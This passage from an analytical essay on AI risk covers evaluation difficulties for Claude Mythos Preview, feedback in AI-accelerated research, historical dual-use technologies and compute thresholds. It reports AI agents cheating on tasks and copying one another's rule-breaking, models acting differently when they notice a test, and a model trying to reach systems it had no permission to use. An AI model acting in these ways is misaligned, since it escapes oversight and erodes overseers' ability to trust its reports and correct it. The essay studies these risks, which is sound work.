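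Cheating on a task is far less serious than acting against operators in a way they can't correct. Still, a team in which most agents have started to break a rule is harder to correct than a single agent. Having one AI agent check another's work is a common safeguard, but it becomes weaker if the checker starts to break the rule too, by copying the agent it is checking.

### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

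In 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and its greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a model that tries to do harm less often can still pose more risk if its attempts are more likely to succeed or if people trust it with more.

Models' gain in ability is well documented. For example, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack. If a model's chance of succeeding at a harmful act rose from 1% to 30%, it would have to become 30 times less likely to attempt the act for the risk to stay the same.

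A fall of that size would be very hard to demonstrate. If the older model tried the harmful act once in 1,000 occasions, the newer one would have to try it no more than once in 30,000. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need about 90,000 runs without an attempt. Li and colleagues saw no violations from Claude Opus 4.7 in 80 runs, but because these covered only 40 scenarios, the model could still fail in as many as 8.8% of similar ones. They say their benchmark can't certify a model as safe.

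Even 90,000 clean runs would be inconclusive if models behave differently when they know they are being tested. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no reasoning that suggested models were deliberately underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. Asking models about their behaviour doesn't help much either. In the study of cheating, which included Mythos Preview, models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee as they improve.

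These doubts weaken the claim that Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model, because that claim rests on tests of behaviour. But they give readers more reason to accept Anthropic's warning that it posed the greatest risk. If tests make models look better behaved than they are, models are more likely to misbehave, and therefore riskier, than they seem.

The stronger objection to the warning is that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and a model with few users has fewer chances to cause harm. In the invented example, limiting the newer model to 5,000 opportunities a year would bring expected incidents back down to 0.1. So Mythos Preview may have been the riskiest model per opportunity without being the riskiest overall.

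Limiting a model's access works whether or not the propensity tests are right, but operators are giving models more access. AISI found that people increasingly trust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. Access limits also work only if the model stays within them. The model that set off AISI's security alert was trying to reach systems it had no permission to use, and these limits will become less effective as models get better at breaking into computers.

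## Whether AI that speeds up AI research creates a threshold

Developers now use AI models for much of the research that produces the next models. If better models speed up that research, general capability could start to accelerate. Dangers that rise smoothly with capability would then arrive sooner than expected from past progress, and several could arrive at nearly the same time.

### The arithmetic of feedback

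Suppose that researchers make one unit of progress, and that the improved model helps them make k further units. Those k units help bring another k², and so on. While k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.5 the total is 2 units, and at k = 0.9 it is 10. At k = 1 it has no limit. Small changes in k affect the total much more when k is near 1. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a unit, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10 units.

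In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and keeps growing if it leads to more than one. Adding a little uranium moves that average smoothly from just below one to just above it, without changing how the neutrons behave. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could pass a similar point once AI systems build smarter systems, which build smarter ones in turn.

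A nuclear chain reaction is fast because each round takes a tiny fraction of a second. Rounds of AI research include experiments and training runs, which can take weeks or months. At k = 1.1, progress per round doubles about every seven rounds. That would take more than three and a half years with six-month rounds, but about seven weeks with one-week rounds. So even if k passes 1, people might have years to respond.

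Diminishing returns could also pull k back below 1. Suppose k starts at 1.2 but falls by 10% each round because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Progress per round rises twice and then shrinks, for a total of about eight units. But k could rise as AI takes over more of the research. The uranium comparison shows that smooth causes can have an abrupt result, but not which of these effects is stronger.

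### How much progress extra research labour buys

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of AI research from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The key parameter is 0.55, which means that 1% more research labour, human or AI, speeds up software progress by about 0.55% if the computing power for experiments stays the same.

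| Increase in research labour | Pace of progress with the same computing power | Pace if computing power grows as much as labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 100 times |

Adding diminishing returns to this model produces a threshold. Suppose each doubling of software quality takes 50% more research effort than the last. With a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, labour has to grow about 2.1-fold per doubling to maintain the pace, because 2.1^0.55 is about 1.5. Progress keeps accelerating if better AI multiplies labour by 2.2 with each doubling, but gradually slows if it multiplies labour by 2.0.

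Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes more than doubling the pace of software progress, because developers also improve models by training them with more computing power. Suppose software supplies six of every ten units of progress and growth in training compute supplies four. To double progress to 20 units while training compute grows at its old rate, software has to supply 16, or 2.7 times as many as before. In Greenblatt's model, that takes about six times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, or perhaps ten once researchers have used up more of the easy ideas.

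Estimates of how much AI has increased research labour vary widely. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a 12-fold increase. But METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, partly for its sample size and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead looked at how much code Anthropic's contributors merged. They merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, from which Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

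In the six-to-four example, doubling labour would speed up overall progress by 28%, and increasing it 12-fold would speed up progress by 175%. Reports about labour are therefore compatible with anything from a modest to a dramatic acceleration, so direct measurements of progress are more useful.

### Measurements at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview's gains were above trend but had causes other than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic was less confident of that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

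By November 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, had concluded that AI was probably the main cause of faster progress at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work at the company, with about 15 interviews and access to internal data on released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

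The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and an estimate that falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has no natural units, so "twice as fast" partly depends on how the index's designers set the scale.

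The claim about AI's share is harder to check than the claim about speed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection is about computing power for experiments, which a company has good reason to buy more of when its researchers suddenly get more done. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. AI may have caused the extra purchases too, but a feedback loop that needs more chips at every round can't run faster than chips can be supplied.

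In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because it trained models to reason, rather than because of AI agents. OpenAI's pace on the Epoch index roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents for that, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled once, in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reasoning a year later. Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined.

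METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give its judgement more weight. But nostalgebraist's comparison shows that a company's pace can double without AI doing the research. If one new training method caused the acceleration, Anthropic's scores should now follow a steeper straight line, but if each improvement in AI speeds up further AI research enough, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of faster progress is too short to tell which is happening.

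Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. The company first told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then stated on 10 November, in an amended S-1 (a filing for its stock-market listing), that it had. It based that statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Because Anthropic's announcement is partly a forecast, it adds little to METR's measurements as evidence of how fast progress was in 2026.

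### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's figures show a much sharper break, but in a narrower measure. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the training that makes it a useful assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

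gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its co-founder, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have made further quick gains by using computing power that it had not yet put into pretraining. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation to beat. If it is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

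Loss is also an incomplete guide to general capability. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Lorica (2026) gives the example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two indexes of general capability did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models benefit from producing longer outputs. The break in the loss trend is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved abruptly, but weak evidence that progress in its models' general capability sped up sevenfold or that AI was responsible.

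### Fast forecasts and reasons for doubt

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimates to calculate that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which corresponds to a k of about 0.4 in the feedback formula. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which gives a k between about 0.2 and 0.6 if AI's share is 80%. The conversion is rough because a better model keeps helping researchers for as long as they use it, while the formula counts its help only once. Still, progress could continue at 1.7 times its historical rate for years without runaway acceleration.

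Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

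These forecasts changed quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Even the member who expected the fastest progress put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%, and in that member's model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was below 4%.

The new forecasts don't depend on a runaway feedback loop. Extending the recent pace with no further acceleration gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic staff report gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. But the methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. If METR's estimate or the staff reports are too high, several of the dates are too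 early.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then explode. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that automation is near, but only moderate evidence for an explosion. An explosion requires the feedback loop between better models and faster research to keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. Better models have to supply much more research labour, that labour has to add to research effort without being held up by experiments, and the added effort has to produce still better models.

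Recent evidence is strongest for the first of these steps, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in labour. Anthropic's doubled pace is also evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large speed-up. A shortage could still begin to matter later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

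*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and AI may improve more slowly at tasks without them, such as choosing which research problem to work on. The evidence makes a period of faster progress likely but doesn't yet show that k will reach 1.

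### Dangers that arrive together

Some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Even a much smaller acceleration would change how dangers arrive. If four dangers became serious when the best model scored 14, 28, 42 and 56 points above today's best on the Epoch index, they would arrive about a year apart at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

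| Points above today's best model | Arrival at a steady 14 points a year | Arrival if each 14 points takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 28 | 24 months | 18 months |
| 42 | 36 months | 21 months |
| 56 | 48 months | 22.5 months |

The last three dangers arrive over two years at the steady pace, but within four and a half months with acceleration. A graph of harm potential against capability would look the same in both cases, but someone following events by the calendar might conclude that a single breakthrough had caused all the dangers. Something would have to slow the growth in the last column, because otherwise capability would become infinite after 24 months.

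Acceleration also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a regulator needs six months to develop safeguards against each danger after it appears, and can work on only one danger at a time. At the steady pace, it finishes each set of safeguards six months before the next danger arrives. In the accelerated case, the third and fourth dangers both arrive while it is still working on the second.

Dangers that depend on physical work would arrive less close together. Faster AI research doesn't make cells grow faster, and an attacker who needs months in a laboratory would still need much of that time. But a cyberattack can begin as soon as somebody has access to a capable model. Faster AI research could therefore bring new cyber and loss-of-control risks close together, while biological harm came later.

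Automating AI research could also make loss of control more likely, because a company has to give its models access to the code and experiments that shape their successors. The models' opportunities to cause harm would then grow along with their abilities, and a model with the wrong goals could influence the next model's training. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If progress were also accelerating, developers would have less time to discover the problem before the next model was ready.

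## What earlier dual-use technologies show

Evidence about AI covers only a few years, so there is limited evidence on whether harm rises smoothly or in steps. Several older technologies were also dual-use, meaning people could use them for good or harm, and some have histories of more than a century. Harm from these technologies often rose in steps. Most of the steps came when more people gained access to a technology, and only a few when the technology itself suddenly improved.

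### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group, spent several years looking for abrupt technological progress. It measures a jump by how long the same gain would have taken at the earlier pace. AI Impacts (2019) calls a jump substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress, and large if it represents at least 100. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year, and a new device beats the last record, set five years earlier, by 250 units. That gain represents 125 years of progress, and five years have passed, so the jump is 120 years. The jump counts as robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to make it surprising.

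*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, such as building height and the speed of Atlantic crossings. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

The 32% is too high for technology in general because the researchers looked specifically for jumps, asking the public to suggest abrupt changes and searching online for steep graphs. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 (24%) had shown a big jump, and guessed that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These are quick judgements by one person, who admits that an interest in jumps may have produced false positives. Large jumps therefore seem uncommon, but not rare enough for planners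 to ignore.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Ocean liners held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times their speed. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but until 1919 none had flown the roughly 1,600 miles required, so their speed didn't affect the record. Once they had the range, years of gains in speed showed up in the record all at once. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks anyone who had followed rocket progress could have predicted it. An AI model that gets steadily better at each step of a long attack, but can't yet finish one, is in a similar position to those early aeroplanes.

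The size of a jump can also depend on which curve the researcher draws. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

AI Impacts calls an advance a substantial jump if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and nothing in AI has come close to that standard. The group examined chess programs and image recognition and found no substantial jump in either. Even Claude Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. But a standard based on years doesn't suit a field that moves this fast. The time horizon for cyber tasks has been doubling every 4.7 months, so ten years of progress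 is more than 25 doublings. To count as a substantial jump, a single release would have to raise the horizon from 16 minutes to about 1,500 years.

A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argues that, with enough hindsight, almost any development looks continuous to somebody who tracked the right number. The commenter would rather ask whether the development surprised decision-makers. Large ships improved gradually in Europe, for example, but may have seemed like a sudden change to the Aztecs. The commenter's question is more useful to a regulator, who can be surprised by a change that takes only seven months.

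Jumps may also signal that more fast progress is coming. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a regulator who sees a model leap ahead of its trend should plan for continued fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

Both surveys measured technical performance, such as speed or size, rather than harm. To see how harm grew, we have to look at individual cases.

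### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to nearly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. By 1960 the best were 5 million times as powerful, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the 1945 jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace.

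A new physical effect made this jump possible, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to a different kind of jump, the nuclear chain reaction. Grace points out that their comparison concerns how a single pile of uranium goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive, not how much bombs improved between 1940 and 1945.

The atomic bomb enormously increased the damage one aircraft could do in 1945, but there may have been no jump in damage per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 prices, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough, and it favors TNT because it leaves out the cost of turning TNT into a finished weapon.

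The weapons then spread slowly. About 90% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, went on factories and producing the nuclear material. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that this industrial effort was part of the breakthrough, and that people wrongly credit the physics alone.

Experts expected more countries to overcome the material barrier. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s (CSIS, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*). After India's first test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. Yet only nine countries had nuclear weapons in January 2026 (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

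Scarce material explains only part of this restraint. Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation* notes that countries of modest means, including Pakistan and North Korea, built the bomb once they were determined to. It argues that most governments decided the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. Alliances protected them, export controls and the threat of sanctions discouraged them, and a norm against acquiring the weapons developed. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, also treats demand for the weapons as the main factor, based on the history of uranium centrifuges in 20 countries. CSIS attributes some of the restraint to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

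These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because producing the material takes large plants and years of work, which gives other governments time to notice a weapons programme and to bargain, threaten or offer protection. If a country could have made a bomb in a month from ordinary supplies, diplomacy would have been much less likely to work.

The potential for harm from nuclear weapons also fell for a time while the technology kept improving. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons. SIPRI counted 12,187 worldwide in January 2026, nearly 80% fewer, though it expects the number to start rising again. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

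### Dynamite and the AK-47

Dynamite was a much smaller technical advance than the atomic bomb, but small violent groups could get hold of it. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and mines and railways soon used it widely. In 1881 Russian revolutionaries used it to kill Tsar Alexander II. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that dynamite started the first worldwide wave of modern terrorism, in which anarchists killed or injured thousands of civilians.

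In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, Cronin (2020) explains the contrast between dynamite and the atomic bomb by distinguishing closed innovation from open innovation. Under closed innovation, governments or scientific elites restrict access to a technology, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. Under open innovation, ordinary people can buy the technology, experiment with it and find new uses for it, as with dynamite, which anyone in Oregon could buy for 36 cents a pound.

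In *Power to the People*, Cronin includes a map of attacks as part of her evidence that access to explosives mattered. According to Hammes's (2020) review of the book, *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a circle with a radius of 150 miles covers more ground than England, and manufacturers presumably built factories near mines, railways and cities, where labour disputes and radical politics were also common.

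Hammes reports that European controls on explosives reduced the number of bombings in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The United States didn't impose such controls, and bombings there continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. Harm in Europe therefore fell even though dynamite remained just as powerful. But the two places differed in many other ways, so regulation may not fully explain why bombings fell in Europe and continued in the United States.

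New communications technology also increased the harm done with dynamite. Undersea telegraph cables carried news of bombings around the world, and mass-market newspapers reported them in detail. Successful attacks drew recruits to anarchism, who carried out more attacks. Without the telegraph and the popular press, dynamite might have led only to a series of local crimes.

The AK-47, a Soviet assault rifle, shows the effect of access more clearly because it began as a closed technology. *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) summarises Cronin's history of the rifle. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948 and kept it secret, and did not supply it even to North Korea during the Korean War. It first appeared abroad in 1956, during the Hungarian uprising. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Union then used the rifle to win allies and pay for goods. Factories in China,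 Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making it, and Yugoslavia copied it without permission.

Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against governments from 1900 to 1949, and 55% after 1950. Cronin thinks the Kalashnikov rifle contributed but was not the only cause. Its effect would be hard to separate from the collapse of the European empires and the money and training that both superpowers gave rebels in the same decades. The rifle's spread is easier to explain. It was already a good weapon in 1948, but it spread because Soviet export policy changed after 1956.

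Cronin concludes from these cases that violent groups choose weapons that are cheap, simple, effective, and easy to obtain, carry and hide. They also favour weapons that work in many settings and combine well with other technologies. They have seldom used the most advanced technology available, and have mostly found new uses for common products.

Deborah Avant, one of the roundtable's reviewers, objects that almost every feature on the list also makes a technology useful for good purposes, so a regulator can't use the list to decide what to restrict. Avant also wonders why Cronin chose these two weapons and not others. This choice is a weakness in the theory, because Cronin started from weapons that violent groups are known to have adopted. A proper test would also include cheap, simple and portable technologies that violent groups ignored, of which there must be thousands.

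### Biology

The price of synthetic DNA fell roughly a hundredfold between 2000 and the late 2010s, but biological attacks did not become noticeably more common. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread anthrax or other airborne biological weapons. One was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s. The other was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

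*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No biological attack came close to causing mass casualties in either period.

Aum is the most informative case because the cult tried both biological and chemical weapons. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied both programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Their team interviewed key members, some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The biological programme failed, but the chemical programme led to the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people. Both programmes had the same leaders, money and intentions, so the different outcomes probably came from differences between biology and chemistry.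 CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view that biology demands a "hands-on feel" that comes only from laboratory work, and that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists.

Governments have had similar trouble. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares state programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq, with Aum's. She concludes that success depended heavily on keeping skilled teams together and letting them share what they knew. Secrecy and political interference disrupted that cooperation, so money and equipment contributed less than outsiders assumed.

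On this account, cheaper DNA made little difference because a lack of know-how, rather than the price of DNA, held people back. The eight-week trial of mid-2025 models did not show that AI supplies this know-how, but if models come to do so, cheap DNA could start to matter a great deal. When one obstacle blocks the effect of every other improvement, we should expect the potential for harm to stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly.

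The lack of catastrophes so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, because catastrophes are rare even when the risk is serious. The Forecasting Research Institute's two figures for the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic are 0.3% and 1.5%. At 0.3%, the chance of 25 years without one is 93%. At 1.5%, it is 69%. The risk could therefore have been five times as high throughout the past quarter-century, and we would still most likely have seen no such epidemic.

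Failure does not always deter people. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum, and a group that keeps trying is more likely to succeed eventually.

### Leaked cyber tools and cheap drones

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools, reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later, attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 34% of National Health Service trusts in England. In June attackers used the same tool in NotPetya, which the White House later called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

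The tool was no more powerful in May 2017 than in March, but the leak had let many more people use it. Microsoft had released a fix in March, before the tool became public, so the attacks did most of their damage on computers whose owners had not installed the fix. The harm rose abruptly that spring without any unusual change in the world's best hacking capability.

Violent groups got consumer drones from shops, not through a leak. Companies competed to make small drones cheaper and easier to fly, using parts the smartphone industry already produced in huge numbers. By 2017 the Islamic State group was using commercial and homemade drones against Iraqi forces. Hammes reports that the group flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving. Between 2015 and 2017, separatists in Ukraine used small drones to attack four ammunition depots, destroying hundreds of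 thousands of tons of ammunition.

These drones were far less capable than those the American military had been flying for years. They did so much damage partly because the Iraqi soldiers they targeted were unprepared and could only shoot at them with small arms, which rarely worked. As with the leaked hacking tools, the harm depended as much on the defences as on the technology.

### The causes of the steps

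| Technology | How capability grew | How harm or the potential for harm grew | Main cause of any step | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Huge jump in 1945, then more growth | Potential jumped, then spread to few countries | New physical effect | Limited: training the best models needs scarce equipment, but copying them doesn't |
| Dynamite | One clear advance in 1867 | Wave of bombings from about 1880 | Access, helped by the telegraph and newspapers | Moderate: cheap, useful and popular with industry |
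| AK-47 | Little change after 1948 | Spread widely after 1956 | Access, through Soviet exports | Moderate: the owner chose to release it |
| DNA synthesis | Steadily cheaper for decades | No matching rise in attacks | None so far | Moderate: other obstacles can hide its effect |
| Leaked cyber tools | No change at the time of the leak | Sudden worldwide damage in 2017 | Access, through theft | Strong: software that anyone can copy |
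| Consumer drones | Steadily better and cheaper | Rapid rise in attacks in the mid-2010s | Access, helped by smartphone parts | Moderate: a mass-market product with new uses |

Only one of the six cases involved a step that came mainly from a leap in capability. In four others, the step came when more people gained access, sometimes with help from a second technology. Six famous cases are not a fair sample, so the table can't be used to estimate probabilities. But the cases suggest that a regulator who watches only the most advanced AI models could miss the events that matter most, such as the theft of a model or the release of an open-weight one.

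Nuclear weapons are the most popular comparison for AI but one of the least apt. Asterisk identifies one real parallel: training a leading model takes large clusters of computers that inspectors could find, much as making a bomb takes uranium plants. But inspectors know which nuclear activities are dangerous, and there is no similar agreement about AI. The parallel also ends once training is over, because a thief can't copy a stolen warhead but can run as many copies of a stolen model as the available computers allow.

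Leaked cyber tools are a better guide than physical weapons to how fast AI could spread. Russian revolutionaries killed the tsar with dynamite 14 years after Nobel patented it, and the AK-47 took eight years to appear outside Soviet hands. One leaked hacking tool caused worldwide damage within a month. Diplomats had decades to build the controls that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but they would have far less time after an AI model leaked.

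In 2020 Cronin classed AI as an open technology because private companies were developing it for a mass market, but that is only partly true of the models of 2026. Developers have restricted some of the strongest models to selected partners, much as the Soviet army kept its rifle to itself, while comparable open-weight models have tended to follow within about a year. AI may therefore shift from closed to open with each new generation of models.

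The other major difference is breadth. Dynamite changed what bombers could do but did not make it easier to spread disease or spy, so governments could respond to one danger at a time. A new release of a general AI model can be better at hacking, biology and persuasion at once. It can also make existing technologies more dangerous, by making drones easier to steer or laboratory work easier to plan. Progress elsewhere could therefore change the level of harm in a domain where it has been flat for decades.

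None of these cases helps us assess loss of control. Dynamite, rifles and hacking tools did harm because people used them, carelessly or on purpose, and none could form a plan against its owner. Evidence on that half of the question has to come from AI itself.

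## How thresholds are set and threats are ordered

Governments and AI developers have to decide which models need extra safeguards without knowing exactly how harm rises with capability. Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, which treats risk as following general capability, while developers have mostly set a separate threshold for each danger.

### Lines drawn by training compute

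The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above that threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they decide when a model's abilities could contribute to a catastrophe. The law lets each company set its own thresholds for particular dangers.

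The case for basing thresholds on computing power is mainly practical. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call computing power "a very imperfect proxy for risk", but easy to measure and to forecast early in development. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous skills. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

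Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changing quickly because better data and training let small models outperform larger ones. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for any given level of ability by two-thirds every year. In two years, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today, the EU's threshold, with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, or one-ninth as many. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but that would also catch more harmless models. No practical threshold would catch every narrow biological design tool, because some need far less computing power than a leading general model.

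Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. The experts disagreed about the role of compute thresholds but widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They also generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. This last finding is weaker, because the experts were not asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and the questions may have suggested that they were.

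The dispute is smaller than it looks, because the right trigger depends largely on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Computing power is a good enough trigger if the developer only has to notify a regulator and run some tests, since a false alarm wastes little effort. If the developer has to block users or delay a release, a false alarm does more harm, so the trigger should measure the danger more directly.

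### A separate line for each danger

The table shortens the main levels in three developers' frameworks. OpenAI's come from its April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

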